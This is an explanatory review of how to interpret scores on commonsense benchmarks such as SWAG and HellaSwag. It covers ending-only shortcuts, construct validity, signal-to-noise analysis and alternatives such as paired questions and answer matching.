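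If BERT and a prompted model both scored 75% on SWAG's endings alone, the scores would mean different things. BERT's score would show that single endings, with the shared noun phrase, contain enough clues to reach 75%, whether from the generator's style or from events that are implausible in any context. The prompted model might have used the same clues or reconstructed many of the scenes, and its accuracy alone wouldn't show which.

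Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger tested whether comparing options helps models by also asking them to judge each option as true or false by itself. To make the scores comparable with those for choosing among four options, they gave a model 1/*n* of a point if it called *n* options true and the right one was among them, nothing if it called only wrong options true, and 0.25 if it called none true. On ARC and MMLU, models did worse this way than when they saw all the options together, so comparing options must have helped them. On HellaSwag, the benchmark most like SWAG, LLaMA-2 also did better with the endings together, but Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with them apart. Those two models gained nothing from comparing the endings, which they would have to do to infer a context, but this may be because the long endings made the joint prompt harder for them.

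### How BenchMarker flags shortcuts

Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, turned question inference into an automatic check on benchmarks. Their toolkit looks for questions that appear online, errors in how questions are written, and shortcuts in the options. The shortcut check has three steps:

1. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each answer from the options alone and guess the missing question.
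2. Another model judges whether each guess matches the original. A guess also counts as a match if knowing its answer would probably be enough to answer the original question.
3. The toolkit takes a majority vote, and flags a question if the models found the right answer without inferring the right question.

The results differ greatly from those of an ordinary options-only test.

| Benchmark | Answered from the options alone (%) | Flagged as having a shortcut (%) |
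|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 88 | 20 |
| HellaSwag | 84 | 14 |
| TruthfulQA | 83 | 6 |
| ARC | 55 | 6 |
| Social IQa | 52 | 23 |
| MMLU | 49 | 9 |
| SuperGPQA | 27 | 10 |

This measure is too generous. It accepts five in six of the HellaSwag questions that the models solved without the context, because the models could also guess the context well enough. But the prompt asks for an answer first and the missing question afterwards, so a good guess doesn't show that the inferred context led to the answer. If four endings are about bathing a dog, almost anyone can guess that the context is too, and can separately notice that one ending is better written than the rest.

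The researchers checked the matching step against human labels for 271 questions. GPT-5 agreed with the labels 82% of the time, compared with 64% for a baseline that never flags a match. GPT-5 is therefore fairly good at recognising a matching question, but this check doesn't test whether the models used that question.

They also compared ten models' accuracy on different groups of questions, this time with the full input. On HellaSwag, the models averaged 81% on questions that could be solved from the endings and 63% on the others, but 74% on flagged questions and 79% on unflagged ones. Balepur and colleagues see this as a sign that options-only accuracy exaggerates the problem of shortcuts. Another explanation is that a context is easiest to guess when the scene is ordinary, and questions about ordinary scenes are also easier to answer. Excluding those questions from the flagged group would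 make that group harder even if its shortcuts raised scores.

GoldenSwag, the reduced version of HellaSwag, had a slightly higher rate of shortcuts than the original, 34% against 31%. These figures apparently come from GPT-5 alone, answering from the endings. GPT-5 wasn't one of the models used to select GoldenSwag's questions.

### Whether the question is still at fault

The disagreement is clearest on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on the options alone and got 83% on a revised version, where guessing would give at most 50%. They treat this as evidence that multiple choice tests the ability to tell options apart, and recommend having models write their own answers instead. BenchMarker's models also answered 83% of TruthfulQA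 questions from the options, but the toolkit flagged only 6%. The fine-tuned model and the prompted ones may have succeeded in different ways, and the two groups used different versions of the test. Chandak and colleagues' point doesn't depend on how a model succeeded, only on whether it could answer without reading the question.

The two sides also disagree about elimination. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger think ruling out false options shows knowledge. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, consider it unearned credit from the multiple-choice format, and measure its effect by combining the options of several related questions into one list. A model might have to match five questions about a passage to their answers among 20 options, most of them plausible for at least one of the questions. On QuALITY, a test of long reading passages, the best model's accuracy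 fell only from 95.5% to 92.3%, but Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 70.4% to 46.7%. When the researchers filled the list with answers from unrelated passages instead, no model scored below its ordinary multiple-choice accuracy, so the length of the list did not cause the drops.

Pooling made elimination harder, but it didn't make scores depend more on the passage. Without the passage, models lost 56% of their accuracy on ordinary QuALITY questions and 49% on pooled ones. Lucky guesses can't explain the smaller loss, because they are much rarer with 20 options.

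Examiners had the same argument about people long before language models. *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT* (1990) reported that American undergraduates scored well above chance on the reading section of a college entrance exam without seeing the passages. Students with higher verbal scores did better at this, so it evidently drew on a real ability. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the section substantially measured "factors unrelated to reading comprehension". Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, wrote that even carefully constructed tests had this problem. The title of Powers (1995), *Performance by Gender on an Unconventional Verbal Reasoning Task*, describes answering without the passages as a form of reasoning. Both descriptions can be true, because a student may reason well about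 the questions without showing that they can understand a passage.

Whether a question is flawed therefore depends on what it is supposed to test. A model that chooses "trees" because it has guessed that the question is about renewable resources still needs the knowledge that ARC is meant to measure. SWAG is closer to the reading test, because it is meant to test inference from the context. Someone who works out from the endings that the context describes a woman at a piano has used common sense, perhaps a good deal of it, but hasn't inferred the ending from the context.

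## What a high score on such a benchmark is evidence for

Researchers can't measure common sense directly, so they infer it from behaviour such as test answers. Social scientists call such a quantity a *construct*. In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea of *construct validity* for tests of things like personality. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, apply it to AI benchmarks, where it means how far a score is evidence for claims about the ability in question.

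A SWAG score needs both internal and external validity to support a claim about common sense in general. A study has *internal validity* if nothing else, such as a procedural error, could explain its result, and *external validity* if the result also holds in other settings. The terms come from a 1963 book on experimental design by Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley, and Trichelair and colleagues used both to examine commonsense tests.

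### Authorship as a confound

The threat to SWAG's internal validity is a *confound*, something that varies with the thing under study, so that their effects can't be told apart. In SWAG's validation and test sets, the right ending is always the human-written one, so adding more questions of this kind wouldn't separate the effect of being right from the effect of being written by a human.

Distinguishing the ability to choose correct endings from the ability to recognise human writing requires questions where authorship doesn't reveal the answer, such as the training questions whose four endings all came from the language model. A system that only recognised human writing would have much less information for answering these. The published accuracies don't cover them because the validation and test sets leave them out. They would be an imperfect test, since usually only one worker chose the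 answer and implausible distractors would still stand out, but authorship would no longer be a confound.

### The argument from a score to common sense

The inference that people drew from BERT's score in 2018 has four premises:

1. Choosing the right ending takes common sense.
2. It also takes the context, because the endings don't give the answer away.
3. There is no other way of using the context and the endings that would produce the same score.
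4. A system that can do this on SWAG can also do it in new situations.
5. Therefore, a system with a high score has common sense.

The experiments on SWAG bear on different premises:

| Evidence | Premise in question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People's reasons for preferring the right ending | The questions take common sense | Partly supports it: just over half the reasons concerned the fit with the context |
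| BERT trained and tested on endings alone | The questions need the context | Contradicts it for most questions |
| Shuffled endings, and distractors that nearly copy the context | No other method gives the score | Counts against it |
| BERT trained on SWAG and tested on HellaSwag | The ability carries over | Counts against it, though HellaSwag is also harder |

The ending-only test mainly weakens the second premise. It has little effect on the first, because rejecting an absurd ending may itself take some common sense.

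The history of the Winograd Schema Challenge, the test about what a pronoun refers to, shows a weakness in the first premise too. Several of the people who designed or promoted the test helped write *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022). They had assumed that the task required common sense because people seem to use common sense to do it. At a competition in 2016, no system did much better than chance, but by late 2019 one had reached 90.1%. Kocijan and colleagues still saw little evidence that such systems could reason consistently about everyday matters, and concluded that they had been wrong to infer a machine's method from a person's. The same inference is tempting with SWAG, because a reader can hardly answer the piano question without picturing the stage.

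Cronbach and Meehl's work suggests a further check. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that tests of the same construct should agree (*convergent validity*), while tests of different constructs should be distinguishable (*discriminant validity*). SWAG does badly on discriminant validity. Picking an ending without the context is a different task from inferring what happens next, yet moving from ELMo to BERT-Large raised accuracy on both by nearly the same amount. The improvement alone therefore doesn't show which ability grew.

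The ending-only result limits what SWAG can show about BERT, but it doesn't show that BERT lacked common sense. A student who could have copied the answers to an exam may still know the subject well. The result is even weaker evidence about the models of 2026, which are far more capable than BERT and which nobody needs to judge by SWAG. Evidence about whether they have common sense has to come from other tests.

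### How often benchmark makers defend their tests

Many benchmark papers offer no such argument. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers from 2018 to 2024 that introduced benchmarks for language models. The review does not cover the conferences where SWAG and HellaSwag appeared, so its findings describe the period after them.

| What the papers did | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2 |
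| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4 |
| Compared the benchmark with others on similar abilities | 35.2 |
| Compared models with people | 32.4 |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0 |

Contested concepts, which have several possible meanings or no clear one, accounted for 47.8% of the definitions. On 46 papers that two people reviewed, the reviewers' agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so small differences between these percentages mean little.

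Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations: define the ability, measure nothing else, choose representative questions, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics, analyse errors, and justify the test's validity. SWAG did fairly well by these standards. Its paper includes a human baseline, an error analysis and a set of models that saw only the endings, but it lacked a model strong enough to find the clues in those endings. A checklist can prompt researchers to run the right test, but they still have to repeat it as models improve.

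### How much of the scale is informative

BERT-Large scored 74.8% on SWAG without seeing the context, and a panel of five people scored 88% on whole questions. From a score of 70% alone, one can't tell whether a system used the context or ignored it completely. Of the 63 points between guessing and the human score, only the 13.2 above BERT-Large's context-free score can distinguish these possibilities.

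However, a system can score below 74.8% and still use the context. ESIM with ELMo scored only 59.2%, but that was 13.5 points more than it scored without the opening sentence. That gain covered about a third of the distance from its own ending-only score, which is the fairer starting point, to the human score. BERT-Large's gain covered about 90% of a much shorter distance. Because the starting point depends on the system, an accuracy score is hard to interpret unless someone has also measured that system's ending-only score.

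The upper limit is even less certain, because the panel answered only 100 questions. Given sampling error alone, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 82% to 94%, which would leave between 7 and 20 informative points. Using the single crowd worker's 82.8% as the limit would leave 8 points. Zellers and colleagues suspected that the real limit was above 88%, because the panel had beaten their own expert. But a system that beats the human score hasn't necessarily shown more common sense. Where people disagree about the best ending, it may be recognising which one came from the original caption.

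A narrower range of HellaSwag scores is now informative, although the questions haven't changed. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on the endings alone and reached 87% accuracy. The table compares this with two earlier results and the human score of 95.6%.

| System that saw only the endings | Accuracy (%) | Points below people |
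|---|---|---|
| Gopher, without fine-tuning | 57 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, without fine-tuning, written answers | 70 | 26 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on the endings | 87 | 9 |

On GoldenSwag, the subset that Chizhov and colleagues had selected to reduce this problem, the fine-tuned model scored 93%.

The 87% shows how much a system could learn from HellaSwag's endings when trained on them, but a system without that training may use them less. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 88.0% for the largest base model in a Chinese open-weight family, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. That is one point more than a model about 400 times smaller reached without the contexts. The DeepSeek model was not fine-tuned on HellaSwag's endings, so it may well have relied heavily on the contexts, but the 88.0% alone can't establish that. The 95.5% in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) is stronger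 evidence because it is level with human accuracy and well above any of these ending-only results, though memorised test questions could still have contributed to it.

Both limits would be easier to interpret if researchers knew how well people do without the context. Zellers and colleagues always showed their human panel the context, and nobody seems to have published a test of people on SWAG's endings alone. If people also scored around 75%, most of the clues would probably be ones a reader can see, such as absurd events and broken grammar. If they scored near 40%, BERT must have used patterns that people don't notice.

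### Whether the task survives the dataset

In the HellaSwag paper, Zellers and colleagues responded to their finding by distinguishing a dataset from the task it tests. BERT had beaten SWAG, which is one set of questions, but the ability to infer what happens next was still worth testing. They would consider the task solved only when researchers could no longer build a harder version of the dataset.

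HellaSwag's distinction between solving a dataset and solving the task is sound, since flaws in a dataset don't discredit the task it was meant to test. Its criterion for when the task is solved, that researchers can no longer build a harder version of the dataset, is less convincing. A perfect generator would write wrong endings that show no trace of machine writing, but some would be as plausible as the correct one, leaving no single right answer. Researchers might then be unable to build a harder version even if no model had any common sense. HellaSwag's captions probably already had this problem to some extent before the human checks.

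Kocijan and colleagues question the task as well as the dataset. They argue that a benchmark made of many short instances of one simple task can probably never test common sense adequately, because someone can always train a system on similar instances and exploit features of the format. They would prefer larger tasks, such as reading a long document and answering open questions about it, or carrying out a new job from spoken or written instructions. Multiple choice has lasted largely because these larger tasks are harder to mark.

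### Flawed benchmarks as a guide during development

Developers often use a benchmark to choose training data. They train small models on several candidate datasets, then train an expensive large model on the dataset that gave the best score. A benchmark can serve this purpose without measuring common sense, as long as it ranks the small models in the same order as large models trained on the same datasets.

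Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, studied what makes a benchmark good at this. Their *signal* is the spread of scores across different models, and their *noise* is how much one model's score wobbles over the last checkpoints, or saved versions, of its training. Each is divided by the average score:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score of the models

noise = standard deviation over the last checkpoints / mean score of those checkpoints

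signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise

Suppose a group of models scores between 40% and 46%, and a typical model's score varies by half a point near the end of training. If the two sets of scores have about the same mean, the ratio of the spread between models to the variation within one model is 6/0.5, or 12. For models with a billion parameters, the measured ratio was 11.8 on HellaSwag, 9.8 on MMLU, 6.6 on the harder part of ARC and 4.2 on PIQA. By this measure, HellaSwag is more dependable than several benchmarks with fewer known faults, even though it is full of artifacts.

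Its record at predicting larger models was mixed. When Heineman and colleagues compared pairs of training datasets, the HellaSwag accuracies of models with 150 million parameters picked the same winner as those of billion-parameter models 74.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. MMLU managed 89.0%. HellaSwag did much better, at 95.3%, when they replaced accuracy at both sizes with *bits per byte*:

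bits per byte = −log₂ p(right answer | question) / length of the right answer in bytes

This formula measures how well a model predicts the human-written ending, without comparing it to the distractors GPT generated in 2019. The ranking became more stable once these adversarially filtered distractors were removed from HellaSwag.

A benchmark can rank models consistently without measuring the ability it is meant to measure. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* tested six models, the largest of which was Gopher, and they ranked in the same order on HellaSwag with and without the context. A developer would therefore have picked the same best model either way. This may not matter when choosing between training datasets, because a model that predicts text better is usually better at other things too. Chizhov and colleagues accept that HellaSwag gives a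 useful engineering signal alongside other benchmarks, but not that it can identify the model with the best common sense.

Developers still use HellaSwag this way. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) averages it with three other tests to compare matched versions of a network design. *HobbyLM* (2026), a report on models built on a hobbyist's budget, gives a HellaSwag score of 43.7% for its billion-parameter model. *DeepSeek-V4* includes HellaSwag, but not SWAG, among the tests for its base models.

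### Reporting the score without the question

The easiest repair is to keep the questions unchanged and publish two scores. Chizhov and colleagues built this into their auditing software, BenCheck, and ran it with Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google.

| Benchmark | Guessing (%) | With the question (%) | Without it (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 50 | 86.4 | 77.1 | 9.3 |
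| Global PIQA, English part | 50 | 84.6 | 79.7 | 4.9 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 79.2 | 64.6 | 14.6 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 58.9 | 49.8 | 9.1 |

Gemma's much higher full score on PIQA than on WinoGrande is weak evidence that it is better at physical reasoning than at resolving pronouns, because reading the question added about nine points on each. Those points made up essentially all of Gemma's above-chance score on WinoGrande, where it scored low, and only about a quarter on PIQA. The English part of Global PIQA has just 100 questions, so the difference there amounts to about five answers.

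A model's score without the question also depends on how the question is removed. Chizhov and colleagues found that Gemma scored 64.6% on HellaSwag with an empty prompt, but 52.3% when a few sentences of meaningless Latin filler replaced the question. The filler may have distracted the model, or the empty prompt may have suited it better. Either way, anyone who publishes a score without the question should state what the model read instead.

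### Pairing questions so that the context decides

Winograd schemas make the context necessary by design. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", *it* refers to the trophy, but if *large* becomes *small*, *it* refers to the suitcase. The two options stay the same, so any clue that doesn't involve the changed word points to the same option in both sentences and is wrong in one of them.

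The same method would work for SWAG if each set of four endings came with two contexts that had different right answers. Suppose a model without the context chooses those two endings with probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂. Then

average accuracy = (*q*₁ + *q*₂)/2 ≤ 50%

because the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1. If the model always makes the same choice, it never gets both questions right. If it chooses at random each time, it gets both right with probability *q*₁*q*₂, which is at most 25%. Giving credit only for complete pairs would therefore leave far more of the scale informative than SWAG does.

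Trichelair and colleagues exchanged the two names in 131 Winograd sentences, which changed the correct answer to the other name. The best version of GPT-2 they tested was right on 67.9% of the originals and 61.8% of the altered sentences. In 36.6% of pairs it chose the same name both times, so it got exactly one of the two right. These figures imply that it got both right in only about 47% of pairs. A smaller version scored 54.2% on each set, slightly above chance, but got both right in about 18% of pairs, less than the 25% expected from guessing. Its separate accuracies did not show how often it chose the same name regardless of that name's role in the sentence.

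Pairing can't block a shortcut that uses the changed word. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", most writing associates *predators* with *lions*, so a system can answer by association. Trichelair and colleagues judged 13.5% of the Winograd questions to be of this type, and the best GPT-2 model got 91.9% of them right, compared with 65.7% of the rest. Pairs are also slow to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the original schemas, managed about three an hour.

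### Asking for the same knowledge in another form

In HellaSwag-Pro, Li and colleagues turned 1,600 questions in English and Chinese into 11,200 new ones, seven from each original. Besides rewording questions and editing contexts, they produced five other variants:

| Variant | What the system has to do |
|---|---|
| Reverse conversion | Read the ending and choose the context that led to it |
| Causal inference | Choose the reason for the events |
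| Sentence ordering | Put the shuffled sentences in order |
| Negation | Choose what the person will *not* do |
| Critical testing | Recognise that none of the original endings fits any longer |

People scored 96.0% on the originals and 96.9% on the variants, so the changes didn't make the questions harder for them. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, fell from 90.0% to 76.1%. It got both the original and the variant right 69.3% of the time, so when it had got the original right, it answered 77% of variants correctly (69.3/90.0), hardly more than the 76% it got across all variants. A right answer to a HellaSwag question was therefore almost no evidence that GPT-4o could use the same knowledge in another form.

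That result bears on the premise that an ability carries over, but it has limits. The variants mix several skills, and a model can fail at negation without lacking everyday knowledge. The average accuracy on negated questions was 9%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that many models kept choosing the usual ending despite the "not". Most of the 41 models chose by comparing the probabilities of the endings, which may make this mistake more likely. All 41 date from 2024 or earlier, so the drop may be much smaller for current models.

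### Letting the model write the answer

The remaining design removes the options. In *answer matching*, a model reads only the question and writes an answer, and a second model checks whether that answer means the same as a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues tested this on MATH, a set of mathematics problems whose answers a program can verify, and measured agreement with the program (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). Multiple-choice marking scored only 0.26, mostly because Qwen2.5-7B, the model under test, picked the right options for problems it couldn't solve without them. A matcher with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97. DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, scored 0.98 with the reference answer but only 0.72 when it had to judge correctness without one.

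Changing the format also changed the ranking of models on two sets of difficult exam questions, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Scores on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20%, which left room for improvement on a test that had looked nearly solved. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when they had options to consider. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could raise its score by giving vague answers or several answers at once.

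The method suits questions with one right answer, and many multiple-choice questions need their options to show what kind of answer is expected. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of the exam questions for such reasons. The method would suit SWAG even less, because almost any scene can continue in several sensible ways. After taking her seat, the pianist might adjust the stool, turn a page or look at the audience. A matcher whose reference answer was "nervously sets her fingers on the keys" would mark all of these wrong. A free-answer version of SWAG would need a long list of acceptable endings for each context, or a judge that could recognise a sensible ending without one. Such a judge would need the common sense that the test is meant to measure.
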